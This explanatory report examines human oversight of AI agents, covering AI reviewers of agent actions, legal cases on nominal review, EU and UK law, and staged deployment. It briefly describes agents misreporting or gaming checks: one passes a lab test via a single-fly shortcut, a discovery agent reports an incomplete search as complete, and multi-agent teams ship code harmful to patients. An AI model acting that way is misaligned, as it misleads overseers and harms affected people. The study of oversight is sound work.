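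Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent kept to its own part, as its instructions usually require, and none took responsibility for the whole program. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

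Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything, and told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but these reviews did not reliably help. Naming one agent safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though results varied by model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In a discovery team, one agent might likewise be responsible for the complete response, including whether the search covered every mailbox.

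### Does she still oversee the work?

OpenAI has a system similar to auto mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions, 720 of which would normally have needed a person's approval. The AI reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses seven. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer alternative, and after the other three it stops and asks the user, who therefore answers three requests instead of 720.

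There is a good case that this person still oversees the work. She decides what the reviewer looks for and which cases come to her, and she can stop the agent. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the AI reviewer handles control while she handles oversight, like a partner whose senior associate checks a junior's drafts. Without the reviewer, she would probably have approved nearly all of the 720 requests, but she has time to think about three.

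The argument against this arrangement is that she sees only what the reviewer stops, so she wouldn't know if one of the 713 approvals was a mistake. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, so about one in ten would have gone ahead without anyone looking. The arrangement also wouldn't satisfy California's guidance, which makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving every output.

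The second answer is right about the individual drafts, which she no longer reviews. She can still oversee the system that produces them, but only if she knows how often the AI reviewer is wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an agent is ready for use, calls for measuring the success rate of review or stating it openly as an assumption. The associate could measure it by checking a random sample of the drafts the AI reviewer approved.

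The firm has no such sample for discovery yet. Its AI reviewer may have an excellent record on contract summaries, but neither the reviewer nor the agent has been tested on discovery.

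## When does oversight become nominal?

A reviewer's oversight is nominal when she has no real chance of catching the agent's errors. Missing an error doesn't by itself make her oversight nominal, because careful people miss errors too. To have a real chance, the associate at the law firm has to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and see what it did on this particular job. She also needs the power to change or stop its work, enough time to use that power, and the freedom to refuse a draft without being marked down for it at her next appraisal.

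### Two lists of conditions

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives a similar list of four components, illustrated with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The components are knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour (such as limits on the data it may open) and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh find that developers mostly provide ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent did.

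In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that to do this reliably, a person needs causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly).

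| What the reviewer needs | Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knowledge | Epistemic access |
| Sight of what it did | Observation | Epistemic access |
| Power to change or stop it | Control and intervention | Causal power |
| Time to act | Part of intervention, which must be timely | An influence on causal power and epistemic access |
| Attention | Not among the four | Self-control |
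| Freedom to refuse | Authority, which employers must grant | An influence on intentions |

The main difference is that the philosophical list includes the reviewer's state of mind. Two people with the same screen and buttons may oversee an agent very differently if one is exhausted or is also responsible for delivering the work. Passi and Singh address some of this by advising employers to provide time, training, staff and authority.

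Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions on their list are the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks any of them is therefore not morally responsible for the errors she lets through, even though her name is on the work, but she may still be legally responsible. Passi and Singh warn that such a reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

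Taken literally, the philosophical definition would also excuse a lazy reviewer, who lacks knowledge because she never opened the file. A better test is whether she could have gained the knowledge with reasonable effort.

### The right answer from one fly

A laboratory case shows why observation should be a separate item on the list. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps the agent had taken.

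A reviewer who checked only the answer would have found no error, but the same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer for the next group of flies. Similarly, a discovery agent that searches one mailbox instead of three gives the right answer whenever the other two contain nothing relevant.

A record of the agent's work isn't enough if nobody can read it in time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

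A well-chosen view of an agent's work can be much quicker to review than the work itself. The laboratory's lead researcher wanted to check whether an agent had correctly marked when a walking fly's leg was on the ground, so he first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These should move in alternation, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can miss errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

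### Power and the freedom to use it

A reviewer may have a button that does nothing, or may object to an output that the organisation then uses anyway. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Such options may also change how reviewers see their job. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding doesn't show that they paid less attention, but an employer could reasonably worry that reviewers in their position would.

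Overseers may also have the power to intervene but not use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report every time she overrides the system may let an output through because she can't easily explain her doubts. They also describe a manager who must both guard against unfairness in a hiring system and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper.

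The associate would face a similar conflict if the partner judged her by how many drafts she finished. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight motivating and satisfying could encourage suitable intentions, though designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Counting a justified refusal as finished work would probably help the associate more than a more pleasant interface would.

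### Four seconds

Courts examined nominal review long before AI agents existed. In October 2011 Ralph Gulko, a lawyer at the New Jersey firm Pressler and Pressler, approved a lawsuit against Daniel Bock over an alleged credit-card debt of about $8,000. Computer records showed that the file had been open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 such lawsuits that day and rejected 10. Bock then sued the firm for misleading him.

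In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, federal judge McNulty (2014) describes how the firm worked. Non-lawyer staff and computer programs checked data from the company that had bought the debt and used it to fill in a standard complaint. Gulko had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If they matched and he saw no warning flags, he typed "GD", for "good".

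Gulko was comparing a form with the data used to fill it in. This would catch a copying error, but if the debt buyer's data were wrong, both screens would show the same mistake. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the document that supposedly transferred his debt to the buyer, although the complaint began by stating that the buyer owned the account. Gulko had the power to refuse and used it ten times that day, but he had not seen the evidence and had too little time. Even an eight-hour day spent on nothing else would have given him only 43 seconds per lawsuit.

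McNulty found nothing wrong with the automation itself. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable enough inquiry to believe in good faith that the facts and law support it. Bock didn't have to prove that the claims about his debt were false, because the signature misled him by implying that a lawyer had looked into the matter.

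McNulty drew on a 2009 New York case in which the judge held that someone else's earlier review cannot replace the signing lawyer's own. A firm that relied on an AI reviewer's approval would presumably face the same objection.

The appeals court did not say how much review is enough. It sent the case back to settle whether Bock had suffered a concrete enough harm to sue (Rendell, 2016, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*). The lower court found that he had and restored the $1,000 judgment, the most the law allowed without proof of actual loss (McNulty, 2017, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*).

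A federal regulator, the CFPB, also ordered the firm and two partners to pay $1 million. It found that lawyers there generally spent less than a few minutes on a case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds, while the firm filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014. The firm won the vast majority of the cases by default because the people it sued didn't defend themselves, so its win rate would have made its reviews look excellent.

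Another court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, accepted far less individual review in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A* (2018). The same regulator objected to 4.2 million letters demanding payment that a law firm had sent over about six years. The firm didn't require a lawyer to review each account before sending a letter, but its lawyers had written the templates, set the criteria for who should not receive one, checked the creditors and supervised the staff. The court held that the lawyers were meaningfully involved, and noted that no specific test exists for meaningful involvement.

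The two decisions can be reconciled. A letter asking for payment is less serious than a lawsuit, and the Ohio firm required a lawyer to look at an account before suing. The Ohio lawyers were also overseeing a system, whereas Gulko signed individual lawsuits, and by signing each one he implied that he had made an inquiry when he hadn't. The partner at the law firm could supervise a well-tested contract agent through sampling and good procedures, but she couldn't honestly certify each discovery response on that basis.

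### Robo-signing and Cigna

Besides having too little time per case, reviewers may approve claims they have not checked, as happened in the American mortgage scandal of 2010. To foreclose on a home in many states, a lender had to give the court a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That allows about a minute for each, 15 times as long as Gulko took, but he was swearing to facts he had not personally checked. Other lenders did the same, and the practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

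Health insurance provides a more disputed example. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program passed the claim to a doctor to refuse. According to the report, doctors could sign off on refusals in batches without opening the patient's file.

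Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures by checking that doctors have submitted the right codes. It added that the check happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, though it can leave a patient with a bill.

Part of this reply is reasonable. If the decision depends only on whether two codes match, a computer can make it correctly and nobody needs to spend time on it. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing and implies a medical judgement that nobody has made. Patients who sued Cigna argue that their insurance plans promised such a judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews were adequate.

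### What users of coding agents do

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. This difference fits the conditions above fairly well. A plan tells the user what the agent intends to do while it is still easy to change, whereas a prompt shows one command, usually a harmless one, in the middle of the job. But users may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds or want something slightly different. The rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

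Many users no longer see some of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, or almost any. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands has a sensible reason to skip the prompts, but doing so removes her chance to refuse the next command.

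Experienced users seem to replace some of this checking with interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), up from about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

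This is plausible, and it would mean a user can approve fewer actions without giving up oversight. But not every interruption corrects a mistake. Users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The averages could also hide two groups, one that watches closely and interrupts often, and another that isn't watching.

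In the same study, people were less involved in harder work done through Anthropic's programming interface. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

### Approval rates and review times

When an agent is usually right, approval rates are a poor test of whether reviewers are checking its work, though they are probably the first thing a suspicious manager would look at. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its outputs and one who never looks approves 100%. That difference is small, and a few mistaken rejections by the second reviewer could erase it.

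The approval rate becomes more useful once the manager knows the agent's error rate. Let *A* be the share of outputs that the reviewer approves and *e* the share that contain an error. She rejects 1 − *A* of the outputs, and these include every error she catches, so her catch rate *c* can't be higher than

*c* ≤ (1 − *A*)/*e*.

The firm's contract agent makes serious mistakes in about 2% of its summaries. If the reviewer sends back only 0.5% of them, she catches at most a quarter of the mistakes, and fewer if some of her rejections are false alarms. For discovery, the firm doesn't know the agent's error rate, *e*, so it can't infer anything about her catch rate from her approval rate.

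The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is hard to interpret for the same reason. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, users could reject every dangerous command and still approve 97% overall. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a more direct measure of how often people miss dangerous commands.

A very short review time can rule out a proper review, because nobody can read a set of discovery responses and check the evidence in four seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret. Easy cases take less time, and a fast reviewer can catch more than a slow one, as happened with two of the cytologists in the FDA's study. Computer records also measure how long a file was open, which may include time the reviewer spent away from it.

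It would help to know what the reviewer opened. If the associate approved 20 drafts without opening a search log, she can't have checked for missing mailboxes, however long she spent. The partner could also question her about the agent's choices, in the spirit of the rule that engineers may not seal plans they didn't direct. European data-protection law also has a test for whether a person's involvement in a decision was meaningful.

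### Planting errors

The firm can measure the catch rate directly by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs, because it knows how many there were to find. If the associate catches 8 of 20, her estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. Twenty errors are therefore enough to identify a very poor review but not to distinguish a fair one from a good one. If she catches none of 10, the firm can be fairly confident that her true rate is below 26%. The firm also has to count how often she rejects correct drafts.

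The result applies only to the kinds of error the firm planted. A wrong date or an invented case is easy to insert, but to plant an incomplete search, the firm would have to remove a mailbox from the agent's search and keep the rest of the draft consistent with the omission. An associate who catches every wrong date may still miss incomplete searches. On untested work, the firm doesn't yet know which errors the agent typically makes, so the first errors it plants are partly guesses. It can improve later tests by copying mistakes found in real drafts.

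Seeding errors can also make a reviewer look better than she is. People tend to object more readily when errors are more common, and a reviewer who knows she is being tested may read more carefully than usual. If the planted errors look different from the agent's own, she may just learn to spot the planted ones. A firm that plants errors routinely needs to vary them and keep their timing secret.

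A high catch rate also doesn't show that her objections have any effect. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, lists both detecting wrong outputs and overriding them as measures of effective oversight. The firm can check overriding from its own records by seeing whether real drafts that the associate refused were corrected before they went out. It should also look at what happened to her after she refused them. If she has refused nothing since the partner complained about a missed deadline, the firm has probably lost her oversight, even if she still catches every planted error.

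## What do laws on automated decisions require, and who is liable when review fails?

An organisation can sometimes satisfy the law with nominal oversight, because some laws mainly require it to appoint a qualified reviewer. Others depend on whether the reviewer actually considered the decision. Both kinds of law mostly protect the people a decision affects, such as job applicants and patients, and they apply alongside the ethics rules that bind lawyers.

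Suppose the law firm opens an office in Dublin and asks its agent, which it has tested only on contracts, to rank 300 applicants for trainee jobs. A recruiter checks the ranking and decides whom to interview. The firm has to consider both the EU's AI Act and EU data protection law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. The agent that ranks applicants would be high-risk. The discovery agent probably wouldn't be, even in Dublin, because the justice category covers tools that help courts and arbitrators, not a party's lawyers.

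Article 14 sets duties for the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

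Article 14 therefore requires the provider to make effective review possible, but nobody has to measure how many bad rankings the recruiter catches. Knowing about a danger may not help her much. The programmers in an earlier experiment knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, yet they missed most of the silent errors.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Article 26 doesn't mention time for review, though a court might decide that a recruiter with four seconds per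 applicant lacks the necessary support.

The Act deals with untested tasks only indirectly, through a system's intended purpose, which is the use described in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider must test the system for that purpose and state its accuracy in the instructions. If the provider sells the agent only for legal drafting and the firm uses it to rank job applicants, the firm has changed the purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation that makes a system high-risk in this way may take on the provider's duties, including testing. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs.

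This comes close to a rule on untested work, but it depends on how the vendor describes the agent rather than on what the agent has shown it can do. If the vendor promotes the agent for almost any kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat recruitment as part of the intended purpose. The vendor must then test the agent for recruitment, and the firm has only a deployer's duties. Moving the agent from contracts to discovery triggers neither set of duties, because neither use is high-risk.

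The firm can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a reviewer, because the draft guidelines, as quoted by Data Protection Report, say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Freshfields adds that human involvement may still support an argument that a system does only preparatory work, which can take it out of the category. Splitting the job among several agents doesn't avoid the category either, because the draft guidelines treat the agents as one combined system.

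None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system in use before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so coverage may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as such a change.

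There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* that agents are not a separate legal category and that the ordinary rules apply to them, but it calls its thinking "only preliminary". In May, it said the guidelines it must issue on Articles 14 and 26 were still to come.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission forum that promotes an open-source tool, argues that an organisation needs evidence of oversight for every consequential action. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data could do each harmlessly on its own, but steal a database by doing them in sequence. One commenter replied that the organisation should first have to justify giving the agent all three permissions. Both ideas are sensible, but Article 14 doesn't clearly require either.

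*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, a provider can't rely on its original tests once the agent has changed, however good the reviewer is.

### A token gesture

The applicants already have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains. There are exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, needed for a contract or authorised by law. If the recruiter's involvement counts, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

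The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, set out a test for human oversight in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* adds that an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having staff rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

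This test applies to the review itself, so it is harder than Article 26 to satisfy with a job title and a training certificate. But it doesn't require the review to catch errors. A recruiter who reads every application carefully and then accepts a bad ranking has been meaningfully involved. Article 22 also doesn't require the firm to check whether the agent has a track record on the task. The firm could consider that in the impact assessment that another part of the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data.

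In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) considered decisions in which a person relies heavily on a machine's output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it only helped the bank prepare its decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

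The court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score that largely determined it would escape Article 22. The case involved three separate parties, so its reasoning doesn't automatically cover a recruiter who follows her own firm's agent. But a firm whose recruiter rejects everyone the agent ranks below 50th would be unwise to rely on her signature to show that a person made the decisions. As with approval rates, frequent agreement with the agent proves little by itself, so the firm would need evidence of how she reached her decisions.

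### Britain's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it was taken without meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

Parliament thus put a version of the regulators' test into the statute, but it also reduced the consequences of failing it. Organisations may now take most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards. They must inform the affected person, let her make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks for it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

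A London firm could therefore let the agent reject applicants on its own and have a person review any rejections that applicants dispute. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, cites the European standard that this reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data. She might review ten disputed rejections much better than 300 rankings. But applicants who don't realise the agent made a mistake have little reason to object. The Act also doesn't require the firm to have tested the agent on recruitment first.

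### A clinician must decide

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer reviews whether treatment is medically necessary. AI may assist with the review, but it may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved may make that decision. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

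The law covers the reviewer's competence and what she must review. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did before this law, would break it if the refusals were about medical necessity. But the statute sets no minimum review time, and a clinician could open every file and still follow the software's suggestion.

It also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and revise them to improve accuracy and reliability. These reviews should eventually reveal when a tool does badly on a new kind of claim. But the law doesn't require insurers to show that a tool performs well on such claims before using it on them, so the first patients with those claims depend on the clinician.

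### What precautions does a reviewer owe?

These laws contain little about who pays when a review fails. In the United States, an injured person usually has to show negligence, meaning that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm.

A well-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a missing attendant. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is owed when its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

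*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. An attendant could have called for help in time to save the barge, so employing one would have been worth the cost.

The formula also applies to the associate reviewing a discovery response. Repeating the agent's search takes her six hours, which cost $1,200. If there is a 5% chance that the search missed a mailbox, and the omission would cost the client $100,000 in penalties and further legal work, the expected loss is $5,000. That is more than the cost of the search, so she ought to repeat it if doing so would reliably find the omission.

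Reviewers often miss things, so the calculation should count only the loss that the precaution would prevent. With a catch rate *c*, the condition becomes

*B* < *c* × *P* × *L*.

If she would catch 39% of omissions, her six hours of checking would prevent an expected loss of $1,950 and still be worth the cost. If she would catch only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, the check would prevent an expected loss of $680. That is less than the check costs, so she doesn't owe it to the client.

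This seems perverse, because the law requires less of people who are worse at a task. But the firm can take other precautions. A program that compares the list of mailboxes with the search log might cost $50 per case, and would be worth the money even if it caught only 2% of omissions. If it caught 95%, the remaining expected loss would be $250, and the associate could reasonably stop repeating searches.

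On untested work, nobody knows *P*. Repeating the search is worth $1,200 whenever *P* is above 1.2%, provided the repeat reliably finds omissions. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 250 error-free searches to show with 95% confidence that *P* is below that. A court wouldn't demand this kind of proof from the firm, and the client would have to prove negligence. Judges seldom have such numbers and judge lawyers largely by what competent lawyers do. Still, a firm that knows the work is untested can hardly argue that it had good reason to think the risk was small.

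### When no reviewer could have caught the error

Htin argues that the Hand formula breaks down when oversight is beyond human ability (*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* digest). In Htin's example, a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns no doctor can see. A doctor cannot verify the result, so the burden of verifying it, *B*, approaches infinity. Either the formula then implies that nobody was negligent, or a court reasons backwards from the injury and assumes that somebody must have been.

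Htin also argues that people can't keep watching a system closely when it almost always works. If so, reviewers will inevitably break a law that requires constant vigilance. Htin cites the 2021 Sriwijaya Air crash, in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments for several minutes after an automatic throttle malfunctioned.

This argument is strong when applied to a doctor checking by eye, but the hospital has other options. It could order a biopsy, compare the AI's results with later diagnoses, or delay using the system until someone has run a trial. Each option imposes a finite burden that a court can weigh against the expected loss. If the doctor cannot perform a check, that is therefore a reason to examine the precautions others could have taken.

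To win a negligence claim against the associate, the client also has to show that the associate's carelessness caused the loss. If she spent four seconds on the draft but a careful reading would have missed the same error, the claim would probably fail. She could still face discipline or a claim under a different law, such as the one Daniel Bock used.

The deployer usually bears more responsibility in such a case. The firm chose to give the agent discovery work, knew that it had no track record, and decided who would check it. Suppose that testing the agent on 50 closed cases costs $30,000, and that the firm will use it on 500 live ones with an expected loss of $5,000 each. The total expected loss is $2.5 million, so the test pays for itself if it prevents 1.2% of that. The partners could have arranged such a test, which the associate couldn't have done by herself.

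The developer may know best how the agent fails. If it advertised the agent for discovery without testing it, or knew that an update made the agent hide obstacles and didn't warn anyone, it looks careless too. But American courts generally don't allow negligence suits against a product's maker for purely financial losses. The client has no contract with the developer, and the firm's own contract may limit what the developer has to pay. The client may therefore struggle to recover its losses even from a careless developer. A patient injured by a medical AI system would have a better chance because the harm is physical.

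Htin proposes three sets of duties. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's role around what people can do, and train reviewers on the system's failures as well as its normal use. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers and developers would both have to keep monitoring the system and report failures, which would give courts and insurers better estimates of *P*.

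The first duty includes telling the reviewer when a model is working outside the range of its training data. This warning would help with untested work if it were accurate. The developer's defence is less convincing, because a company could follow a general standard such as NIST's risk framework and keep excellent records without ever testing its agent on discovery. The evidence for this defence should be about the task that went wrong.

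Htin points to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, as a model for shifting the burden of proof. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive imposes strict liability, so claimants don't have to prove carelessness. But it covers injury, property damage and data loss, and wouldn't compensate a client for a purely financial loss from a bad discovery response.

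### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to reviewers without real control, comes from a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was still open. Operators acted on a false belief about the reactor's condition and took much of the blame. A discovery agent that reports a complete search when it has missed a mailbox puts the associate in a similar position.

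Htin's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management and its failure to deal with the inattention that automation tends to cause.

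Courts and regulators sometimes penalize firms and supervisors, not just the person closest to the error, as they did with Pressler and Pressler and with the practice group's head in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Reviewers, especially junior ones, still risk becoming a crumple zone that absorbs the blame, but employers can't count on that to protect them.

### Do oversight mandates make matters worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green found that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign them. Because the policies assume that they can, governments feel free to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and the agencies and vendors responsible can shift the blame to the overseer.

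Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. Private firms have no equivalent of this public approval, but they could reasonably be required to produce the same evidence before relying on a reviewer.

One reply to Green's criticism is that laws rarely require human oversight alone. Article 14 treats it as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which cover accuracy, testing and record-keeping. This answers part of the criticism, though a manager may still find it easier to appoint a reviewer than to improve the system.

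Reviewers also do more than catch errors. Htin cites work by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the different roles a person can play, such as deliberately slowing a decision down or handling a case the system wasn't designed for. A rejected applicant may also want somebody to listen and explain the decision. A recruiter could do that well even if she is mediocre at catching errors, but that doesn't justify a law that relies on her to prevent harm.

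Even poor reviewers catch some errors, so repealing a mandate without replacing it could make things worse. The strongest reply to Green's objection may be that a mandate gives regulators and courts something to enforce. They can use the "token gesture" test against an employer whose recruiter merely clicks "approve", which would be harder if the law didn't require her involvement. The objection is most persuasive against laws that an organisation can satisfy by naming a reviewer, and much less persuasive against laws that require it to show what the reviewer examined and whether she could change the result.

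## How can an agent be given untested work under real supervision?

The law firm can't learn how its agent performs at discovery without letting it do some. The usual compromise is staged release, in which people check everything at first and check less as the agent builds a record.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has been trying this with prescription renewals since January 2026. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that can renew about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and her health. The system then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Normally only licensed people may make this decision, so the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic during the pilot.

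The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of physician review. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

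Fortune (2026) describes a stricter first stage, in which a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract doesn't mention categories, but they greatly affect what the first stage can prove. If 250 renewals contained no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1.2% for the mix of drugs those patients happened to take. But 250 renewals spread over 190 drugs is little more than one per drug, which is almost no evidence about any particular drug. With 250 error-free renewals in each category, the 1.2% bound would apply separately to categories such as heart drugs and antidepressants.

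Even the 1.2% bound is a little too low. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce about 180 recommended renewals, and only those could send somebody the wrong drug. If all 180 were correct, the bound would be 1.7%.

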